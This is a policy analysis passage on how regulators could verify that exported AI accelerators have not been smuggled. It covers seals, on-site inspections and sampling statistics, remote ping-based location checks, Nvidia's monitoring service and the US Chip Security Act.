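The IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium reflects how quickly a State might turn the material into a weapon. An accelerator is useful as soon as someone plugs it in, so a scheme for chips would need another basis for its inspection interval. One sensible basis is how often a buyer places orders. With annual inspections, a front company could receive several more shipments before anyone noticed that the first had disappeared. A check before each large delivery would at least limit the loss to one shipment.

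### What chip controls lack

IAEA seals work as well as they do partly because of where and how nuclear material is kept. Accelerators rarely offer the same conditions.

Nuclear sites are few and mostly fixed. Iran, with one of the most closely watched programmes in the world, has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location. States under comprehensive safeguards agreements must tell the IAEA about the design of their facilities, and the current rules require them to do so as soon as they decide to build one. Iran stopped following that rule in 2021, but every other State with such an agreement and significant nuclear activities follows it. Accelerators can run in any building with enough power and cooling, and BIS has no comparable list of where they are.

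The IAEA also has a standing right of access. By mid-2025, 191 States had safeguards agreements in force, and the IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. A State can still keep inspectors out, but the refusal is itself a breach, which the board can record without proving that any uranium is missing. An export licence could make access a condition of sale, but that condition would be difficult to enforce against a later owner who had never dealt with the seller.

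Much nuclear material is hard to move. A loaded cask of spent fuel can weigh more than 100 tonnes and may stand in the same place for decades, so its seal can stay untouched for years. A server with eight H200s weighs about 130 kg, and two people can wheel it away on a trolley. Some nuclear material is just as portable, and it causes the most concern. A single lorry could carry all of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium, which the IAEA can no longer locate.

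Servers also need repairs. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the 12,500 servers in the large data centre described earlier needed opening each year, technicians would break 625 seals during legitimate repairs, or about 12 a week. BIS could hardly send an inspector each time or trust every owner to fit the new seals. An outside technician could fit them instead, or an electronic seal could record the opening and prompt BIS to request fresh signatures from the server's accelerators.

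Finally, a front company may disappear before it can be held to account for what inspectors find, but a State will still be there. Seventeen months after the IAEA lost access to Iran's damaged sites, other governments could still confront Iran at a board meeting, though they had not persuaded it to let the inspectors in. Among chip buyers, a large cloud company with permanent data centres and a long-term need for new accelerators comes closest to meeting the conditions the IAEA relies on. It would still need to give inspectors access and account for every repair.

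## Inspecting chips at the buyer's site

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officials to some foreign buyers to check that the customer is genuine and has the goods it ordered. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these visits, called end-use checks, as a critical element of the bureau's work. Avellar and her co-author, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have proposed how such a visit could work for accelerators. They published the proposal in August 2026 and again in September, and limited it to methods that BIS could introduce within about a year.

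### The visit

The inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The company sends its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will meet the inspector.
2. On arrival, the inspector checks those people's credentials against the names.
3. The inspector picks a random sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with the ones reported to BIS and with the company's equipment database.
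4. The inspector examines labels and stickers for signs of interference and tests whether the equipment works.
5. The inspector takes photographs that record the time and place, and uploads them to a BIS database with screenshots of the inventory.
6. A report lists the chips, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use it when it plans the next visit or renews a licence.

The second and fourth steps respond to the Super Micro indictment. Besides the dummies and the moved stickers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

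To confirm that the right chips are present, an inspector first needs records of which ones should be there. BIS's licence applications and export filings show how much a buyer has received over the years but not what is in the building now, and its general record-keeping rule doesn't require inventory logs. Data centres with BIS's "validated end user" status must keep such logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending these requirements to others.

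Even a rough count of the servers a buyer has received can help an inspector, who may notice that the building is too small to hold them.

The inspector should also draw the sample from the seller's shipping records, not from the buyer's inventory. A buyer who has diverted 50 servers may leave them off the inventory, and an inspector sampling from it would then find every server in place.

Because serial numbers can be forged, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for screening and then requesting attestation, a signed answer to a challenge, from a powered-on chip. They mention this only in a footnote because it takes more time and resources, but it should probably be a main step. The inspector should bring the equipment that sends the challenge and checks the signature, since a screen supplied by the owner can display anything. Disconnecting the server from the network during the test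 would also rule out an answer from a chip in another building.

Attestation is harder in a warehouse, which may lack the power or cooling to run a server with eight H200s, since one can draw about 10 kilowatts. The inspector could choose a few servers at random and have them taken to a site that can run them. If the company refuses, BIS should record the whole stock as unverified, even if the labels look good.

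### How many chips to check

Nobody can test every chip in a large data centre, so the inspector has to rely on a sample. Let d be the share of items that are decoys, and p the probability that one reading exposes a decoy. A random reading then finds a decoy with probability dp. The chance that n independent readings find at least one is

1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the items are decoys and every reading is perfect, 59 readings give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If readings expose a decoy only one time in ten, 59 readings give a chance of about 26 per cent, and the inspector needs about 600 for a 95 per cent chance. The table gives the number needed in other cases.

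| Share of decoys | Every decoy read is exposed | Half are exposed | One in ten is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

Fifty-nine perfect readings give about the same chance of finding a decoy among 100,000 accelerators as among 1,000, if the share of decoys is the same. But 5 per cent of 100,000 is 5,000 accelerators, worth about $175 million, and BIS would presumably want to detect smaller losses. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 100 of the 100,000 are missing, an inspector would need about 3,000 perfect readings. A scheme's designers should therefore state how many missing chips they want to detect, because "95 per cent confidence" means little without that number.

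When nearly every server is a decoy, as was allegedly the case at Company-1's warehouse, an inspector who picks any one of them and tries to run it will very probably expose the fraud. Reading more serial numbers there would not have helped if the labels were genuine and undamaged, because p would be zero and the formula would give zero for any n.

A few slow, reliable checks are much safer than many quick, unreliable ones when the quick checks could all fail for the same reason. Suppose that reading a label takes one minute and exposes a decoy one time in ten, while attestation takes ten minutes and always exposes it. If 5 per cent of the chips are decoys, both methods take about ten hours to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided that each label reading is independent of the others. But if the same people moved all the labels in the same way and the first one fools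 the inspector, the next 500 may too.

The sample also has to be random, and the owner must not learn it in advance. Smugglers who knew an inspection was coming have reportedly prepared copied serial numbers. Picking the racks on the day of the inspection makes such preparation harder. The inspector should also choose servers from all over the site, because the eight chips in one server are likely to be all present or all missing.

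### Video inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald also describe three ways of checking chips without sending anyone to the site. They rate how effective each method is and how much access it requires.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access | Weaknesses they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Labour, cost, staged replicas, forged labels |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staged scenes, synthetic video |
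| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged scenes, synthetic video |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers, replicas, the need for a registry and trained staff |

"High" means difficult to evade, even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state. The ratings reflect the two researchers' judgment, not tests. For on-site inspection, "high" seems fair if the visit includes attestation, but much too generous if the inspector only reads labels.

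The fixed cameras would work somewhat like the IAEA's. Each would hold a cryptographic certificate to show which camera took the pictures, and would be in view of another camera, which would record anyone who tampered with it. Data centres cannot buy the IAEA's purpose-built cameras. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates, but could not confirm that it records location or time in its footage.

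In a walkthrough, the company's staff carry a camera around the building while a remote auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to open a particular server or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video. For the same reason, the auditor should control the encrypted video link.

These precautions mostly check that the pictures are live and genuine, and do little against a physical replica. An untampered camera in Company-1's warehouse would have sent live, correctly dated pictures of dummy servers. A remote auditor therefore needs attestation at least as much as an on-site inspector does, and video is better suited to following up a visit where someone has already tested the hardware.

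A return request avoids the staged room. BIS picks serial numbers at random from a registry, and each owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check it and send it back. If the chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or doesn't arrive, BIS investigates or sends an inspector. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A flight from southern China to Malaysia or Singapore takes only a few hours, so a 24-hour deadline gives much better evidence than a 48-hour one. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier such as DHL, whose records should make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

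The same sampling formula applies. If 5 per cent of a company's chips were missing, 59 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Five requests a month would reach that number in a year. The 59 accelerators would be worth about $2 million, so it would be sensible to spread the requests out and avoid storing them all at an embassy at once.

An embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's number. Ideally, the staff would also have a test server, so they could plug in the returned module and request a signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The registry would have to be in place first, and they doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would help keep it complete.

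They expect return requests to cause owners little disruption, because data centres replace faulty accelerators anyway and BIS could lend a spare while it had the original. That is reasonable for ordinary servers, but with the sealed enclosures discussed earlier, a technician would have to break into the enclosure to remove one chip. The owner would then need a new seal from somebody BIS trusts. To avoid breaking the seal, the owner would have to send the whole server.

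### Sorting true alarms from false ones

Suppose inspectors check 100,000 seals in a year and somebody has tampered with 0.1 per cent of them. The inspectors detect 90 per cent of the tampered seals and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the untouched ones. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a real seal.

| | Tampered with | Untouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
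| Alarms at the first inspection | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Alarms that a second test confirms | 81 | 10 | 91 |

After the first inspection, only about one alarm in twelve indicates real tampering. If each owner has one seal, an official who treated every alarm as proof would accuse about 11 honest owners for each guilty one.

Inspectors need to run a second test only on the 1,089 seals that the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates, it leaves about 10 false alarms and 81 true ones, but misses nine more cases of tampering. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If hot exhaust air has wrinkled a label, a second inspector will see the same wrinkles. Checking cryptographic signatures from the accelerators behind the label is a much more independent test.

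The result also depends on where inspectors look. If somebody had tampered with 5 per cent of the seals instead of 0.1 per cent, the same inspection would produce 4,500 true alarms and 950 false ones. An alarm at a new company with no known customers therefore deserves more weight than the same alarm at a long-established cloud provider. The number of alarms at a site also matters. A site with 1,000 seals should have about ten false alarms, so a total of 60 alarms would be suspicious unless the site had received a bad batch of labels.

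Honest repairs cause another kind of alarm, in which the seal is broken because somebody really did open the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. That is fewer than five chips a year, so the rate could easily be different elsewhere. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would need 450 replacements a year. If each replacement broke one seal, repairs would break more than four times as many seals as the tampering in the example.

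If 0.45 per cent of accelerators need replacing each year, about 3.5 per cent of eight-accelerator servers would need at least one replaced. Technicians also open servers to change fans, memory and power supplies. Better seals would not reduce the number of alarms caused by this work. The inspector needs a repair record that gives the date, the old and new serial numbers and the technician's name, and preferably confirmation from the manufacturer that it received the faulty chip.

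Repair records would also give BIS a rough check on the owner. At 0.45 per cent, a company with 10,000 accelerators should replace about 45 a year. A company that reported 300 replacements might have poor cooling or a bad batch, but BIS would have good reason to ask where the 300 old chips went.

### What has to follow an alarm

Avellar and Grunewald don't specify a procedure for investigating a suspicious seal, but the arithmetic above suggests what one would need.

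The inspector first has to preserve the evidence by photographing the seal before anyone touches it, taking it away in a closed bag and recording everyone who handles it afterwards. The inspector should also copy the access logs and camera recordings made since the last check, because the owner might otherwise overwrite them, perhaps innocently. Uploading the photographs immediately to a database that BIS controls would prevent later arguments about what the seal looked like.

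The second test should follow during the same visit if possible. If all eight accelerators in the server sign correctly and match the registry, the broken seal is unlikely to mean diversion. It could still mean that somebody tried to extract the chips' keys, so a laboratory should examine the seal. If the chips don't respond, the owner has to explain where they are.

The explanation needs a deadline. BIS's November rule, which addresses a different problem, gives data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". That would be far too long for a missing server, because a front company could receive another delivery and close down in that time. The 24 to 48 hours allowed for a return request are closer to what is needed, with perhaps a week or two for an owner who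 has to find repair records.

The last requirement is a penalty that the buyer cares about. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that the maximum fine under the export-control law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. It quotes an administration official who says this is not enough to deter offenders. For one $280,000 server, the fine could reach $560,000, or two to four times the smuggler's estimated margin. It would therefore cancel out the profit only if smugglers expected to pay it at least a quarter to half of the time. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that only a quarter of smuggling has come to light, and a front company with an empty bank account won't pay anything. Prison is a stronger threat, but only for people the authorities can arrest.

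Fines work against companies that have something to lose. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) lists a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, a $95 million penalty for the software company Cadence and $36 million for Bosch. All three are large, permanent businesses. Bills before Congress could raise the maximum penalty further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

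Losing further supply is probably the most effective penalty for a buyer who still wants more chips. BIS can apply it quickly by holding the next shipment, without first having to find the buyer's assets or win a trial. But with 11 false alarms for every true one, BIS shouldn't stop supplies after a single odd-looking seal. It could hold the next delivery once the second test has failed or the deadline has passed, and release it if the missing chips turn up.

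### Who would do the inspecting

BIS has few people for this work. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. For fiscal year 2027, the administration wants to increase the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions to 669, and the number of officials abroad to 65. Kessler testified that the present staff are "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than they can handle.

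BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so the number has roughly doubled if both figures count the same posts. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports that the new request includes 290 more enforcement agents. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it would need. Sending inspectors to thousands of racks would make such a plan more urgent.

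The 1,089 alarms in the example would give each of the 25 overseas officials about 44 to follow up in a year, or nearly one a week. With 65 officials, it would be about 17 each. They would have to do this on top of their work on every other kind of controlled goods. These figures also exclude the first inspection of the 100,000 seals. BIS could probably manage follow-up visits to the most suspicious sites, but somebody else would have to do the routine checks.

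Inspectors also need access abroad, and more staff won't help if the host government keeps them out. The November rule gives BIS some new leverage, because most buyers in the five countries it singles out now need a licence and BIS could make inspections a condition of granting it. That condition would not cover the exempt companies with US parents, or accelerators that arrived before the rule and have stayed with the same owner.

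BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. But a government that refuses entry to American inspectors isn't necessarily tolerating evasion. It may prefer to investigate for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have stepped up their own inquiries, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. Local officials can enter a building without a diplomatic negotiation. If they let BIS choose the sample and supply the test equipment, a joint visit might be better than one by American inspectors alone.

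Sellers could do much of the routine work, and Nvidia has reportedly been doing more of it this year. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, dates the latest tightening of server checks to about the beginning of July. Two weeks later, Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, described a report that the company had sent out field inspectors, called customers to check that their businesses were genuine, and cut its list of approved buyers. A seller can do this without a court or a treaty, and the buyers Nvidia removed lost their supply immediately.

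In October, US officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It will also require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously voluntary monitoring service, so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, said that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

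Honest buyers bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to the trade publication CRN that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, also reports that he is willing to adopt the tool if it helps his customers get approval. This suggests that buyers may accept a fair amount of checking under an inspection scheme if it leads to a faster licence.

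Inspectors sent by the seller have a conflict of interest, because their employer made the sale and hopes to make another. The auditors who visited Company-1's warehouse worked for Super Micro, whose co-founder is among the accused. Nvidia has less reason to protect any one buyer, but it still loses revenue whenever it catches one smuggling.

Avellar and Grunewald would also allow independent auditors, once BIS has a way to accredit them. But an auditor whom the exporter hires and can replace would have a milder version of the same conflict. BIS could reduce it by assigning an auditor to each site at random, charging the exporter a fixed fee, and occasionally sending its own officials to retest the same servers.

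## Checking a chip's location from a distance

BIS has too few inspectors to visit every data centre, but one computer can contact thousands of chips a day over the internet. In ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its device key, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far from the server it can be. Grunewald, who co-wrote the inspection proposal described above, calls these servers "landmark servers" in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

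### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes T milliseconds and the chip needs at least t milliseconds to sign it, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

200 × (T − t) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, before subtracting any processing time. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 km. A landmark should subtract signing time only if nobody could make the chip sign faster. Otherwise it is safer to use the full round-trip time and accept a looser limit.

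Congestion and roundabout cable routes can only delay a reply, so the landmark can ping a chip many times and keep the fastest result. A quick reply rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip in the next building on a bad connection may reply as slowly as one in Shenzhen.

How quick the reply has to be depends on how close the landmark is to China. The distances here are approximate.

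| Landmark in | Distance to the nearest large part of China | Round trip that rules China out, at fibre speed | The same, at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | Under 20 ms | Under 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | Under 8 ms | Under 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 130 km | Under 1.3 ms | Under 0.9 ms |

Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use the last column. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, and its reply could arrive in time even over a fairly indirect cable. For a data centre near Hanoi, the landmark would have to be almost next door. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location. That seems right for Malaysia or Singapore but optimistic near the Chinese border.

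Landmark servers are cheap by the standards of export enforcement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates, according to Transformer, that a system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at roughly $25,000 a year each, and a firmware update costing perhaps less than $1 million. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so some of that expense may be avoidable.

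### Which chip is answering

Timing a reply locates the chip only if that chip sent the reply. If somebody has copied the device key, the landmark measures the distance to the copy. Tee and Happel proposed their hardware fingerprint for this reason. But the fingerprint takes seconds to measure and the timing limits are in milliseconds, so for now the method depends on the key. An owner who controls both the chip and its network connection may also find ways to mislead a landmark.

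### Chips that do not answer

A ping can't reach a chip in a crate, a warehouse or a lorry, which leaves a large gap because smugglers typically divert chips in transit. US authorities have covered a little of this gap by hiding trackers in some shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) says these shipments came from manufacturers such as Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD.

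A diverted chip will probably never respond from China, because its new owner can keep it off the internet or block the landmark. BIS would then receive no response, which is informative only if one was due. If prosecutors are right about Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, many of its servers may never have been switched on in Southeast Asia. A rule requiring every chip to respond within 30 days of delivery could have given BIS reason to investigate by mid-June 2025, about two months before the auditors came.

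The main benefit of location checks is a shorter list of chips to inspect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 100,000 registered accelerators, smugglers have taken 3,000, and 2 per cent of the remaining 97,000 are offline for innocent reasons. The landmarks then get no reply from 4,940 chips, 61 per cent of which are missing. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, an inspector would have to ask to see 99 chips chosen at random from the whole registry, but only four chosen at random from those that didn't reply.

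Fist makes the same argument less formally, saying that location checks would at least separate the chips that are very likely still in place from the rest. AI Frontiers similarly describes an imperfect check as an early warning that lets BIS act faster. Regular pings also help investigators date a loss. If a chip responded on Monday and stopped responding on Tuesday, they know which week's camera recordings and shipping papers to ask for.

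### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2026. Feldgoise wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, and he describes the results in his interview with Tavenner.

The group considered five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. To be effective, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure, and repeatable. The group judged that only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies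 use any method that meets the criteria.

CSET's verdict is harsher than the ratings Avellar and Grunewald gave two months earlier. They considered random return requests, in which the owner sends a chosen chip to an embassy, about as hard to evade as a visit. CSET's verdict looks right if embassy staff only read the serial number. But if they plug the module in and request a signature, it is difficult to see why a return request should be less secure than a ping that relies on the same key.

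CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The result is strikingly one-sided, but the 10 million scenarios are settings of one model, not independent pieces of evidence. Any assumption they share, such as how often a ping can be fooled, would affect every result. Still, the direction is easy to believe, because even at the top of IAPS's range, a year of landmarks costs about as much as 30 posts in BIS's enforcement unit, and 30 people could not visit every data centre in Southeast Asia even once a month.

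Feldgoise himself says that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up those leads. Cost per detected chip is a slightly unfair way to judge inspections, because a ping detects that a chip is unaccounted for, and someone then has to go and find out why.

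### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could already be used to check roughly where a chip is. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the software uses the chips' confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

An Nvidia official told Reuters that the location would be about as accurate as other internet services can provide. That is good enough for a streaming company deciding which films to show, but its customers don't usually have millions of dollars at stake. For export control, it matters a great deal whether the chip itself signs the reply that Nvidia times or the program on the owner's server could answer for it. It also matters who runs the landmarks, because BIS could set up its own and not have to take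 the seller's word for the result.

Coverage is also limited. The service monitors about 100,000 chips, far fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds might not apply to a front company that buys through a reseller and never presents itself as a cloud provider.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the amended text's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman claims no legal training, but quotes enough of the text for readers to follow it.

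| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce must issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce must assess "enhanced" mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If it finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them, up to two years later |

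The deadlines in every row but the last run from the day the Act becomes law. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, and on-site audits count. The Commerce Department would choose. So the Act doesn't require pings, and in principle a scheme of seals and regular audits could satisfy it.

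For seals, the reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism. It would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. At present, a distributor who notices a torn label doesn't have to report it. Companies would have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, which should prevent some reports caused by innocent repairs and dead network cards.

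Stronger protection would come much later, if at all. Tamper-responsive enclosures are obvious candidates for the "enhanced" mechanisms, but Commerce could take until about the end of 2030 to require any of them. If manufacturers did not start until then, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips with built-in protection would not replace older ones in the most advanced AI development before about 2034.

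Rehman also complains that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Another complaint is that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip but doesn't require it to. This second omission seems more serious, because pings, tags and seals all need such a record.

The bill also limits what officials can demand. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, by an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). The clause stops the government from using the Act to require such features, but a manufacturer could still build them, so the group overstates the clause when it says that the Act "explicitly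 forbids" them. If the clause survives in the final law, it would probably also prevent BIS from using the Act to require enclosures that destroy a chip when opened. An enclosure that only erases a signing key might be acceptable, since the chip would still compute.

The Act may become law as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it along with two other export-control bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a significant endorsement. Congress still had to vote, and the final wording may differ from the March text.

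A scandal in November involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the bills new momentum. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 per cent.

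### Supporters and opponents

The Act has support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs it, and so does Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Both argue that the United States doesn't know where its most important chips go. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the bill prescribes no particular technology, that audits would protect data centres deliberately kept off the internet, and that companies, not the government, would do the checking. The last point is meant to reassure, but BIS would have less reason to trust checks done by a front company.

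The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, responding in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so this is one politician's recollection in support of his own bill. However, it is consistent with what Nvidia has since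 built and sold.

Engineers have shown that the timing for a basic location check works when the chip's owner cooperates. Given the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product, it is hard to argue that such a check is infeasible. A better objection is that nobody has published a trial against an owner who is trying to cheat.

Other critics worry about trust. In the summer of 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what the regulator called "serious security issues" (Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025)). It said that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Days later a senior US official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to improve tracking (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)). Nvidia denies that its chips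 contain backdoors or kill switches. It fears that foreign customers will see little difference between those and a location check, and Transformer notes that some might turn to suppliers such as Huawei.

Checking a chip's location by ping protects privacy fairly well. A ping shows that the chip is within some hundreds of kilometres of a landmark, without revealing its address or the data it is processing. Whoever runs the landmark does learn when the chip is online, and a foreign government may object to American officials collecting even that. Foreign customers also have to trust that the firmware does nothing else, which they can't easily check. Independent inspection of the firmware would help more than further assurances from the US government.

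Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would need vast infrastructure, but a few hundred landmarks are not vast infrastructure. The article is more persuasive when it argues that a chip's location does not show who uses or controls it. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases, though the second might need a licence under BIS's November rule.

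Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced accelerators. If the chip itself enforced the licence, a smuggled chip might stop working, which no location check can achieve. Such enforcement would also closely resemble a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act's supporters have promised for a year and a half not to require.
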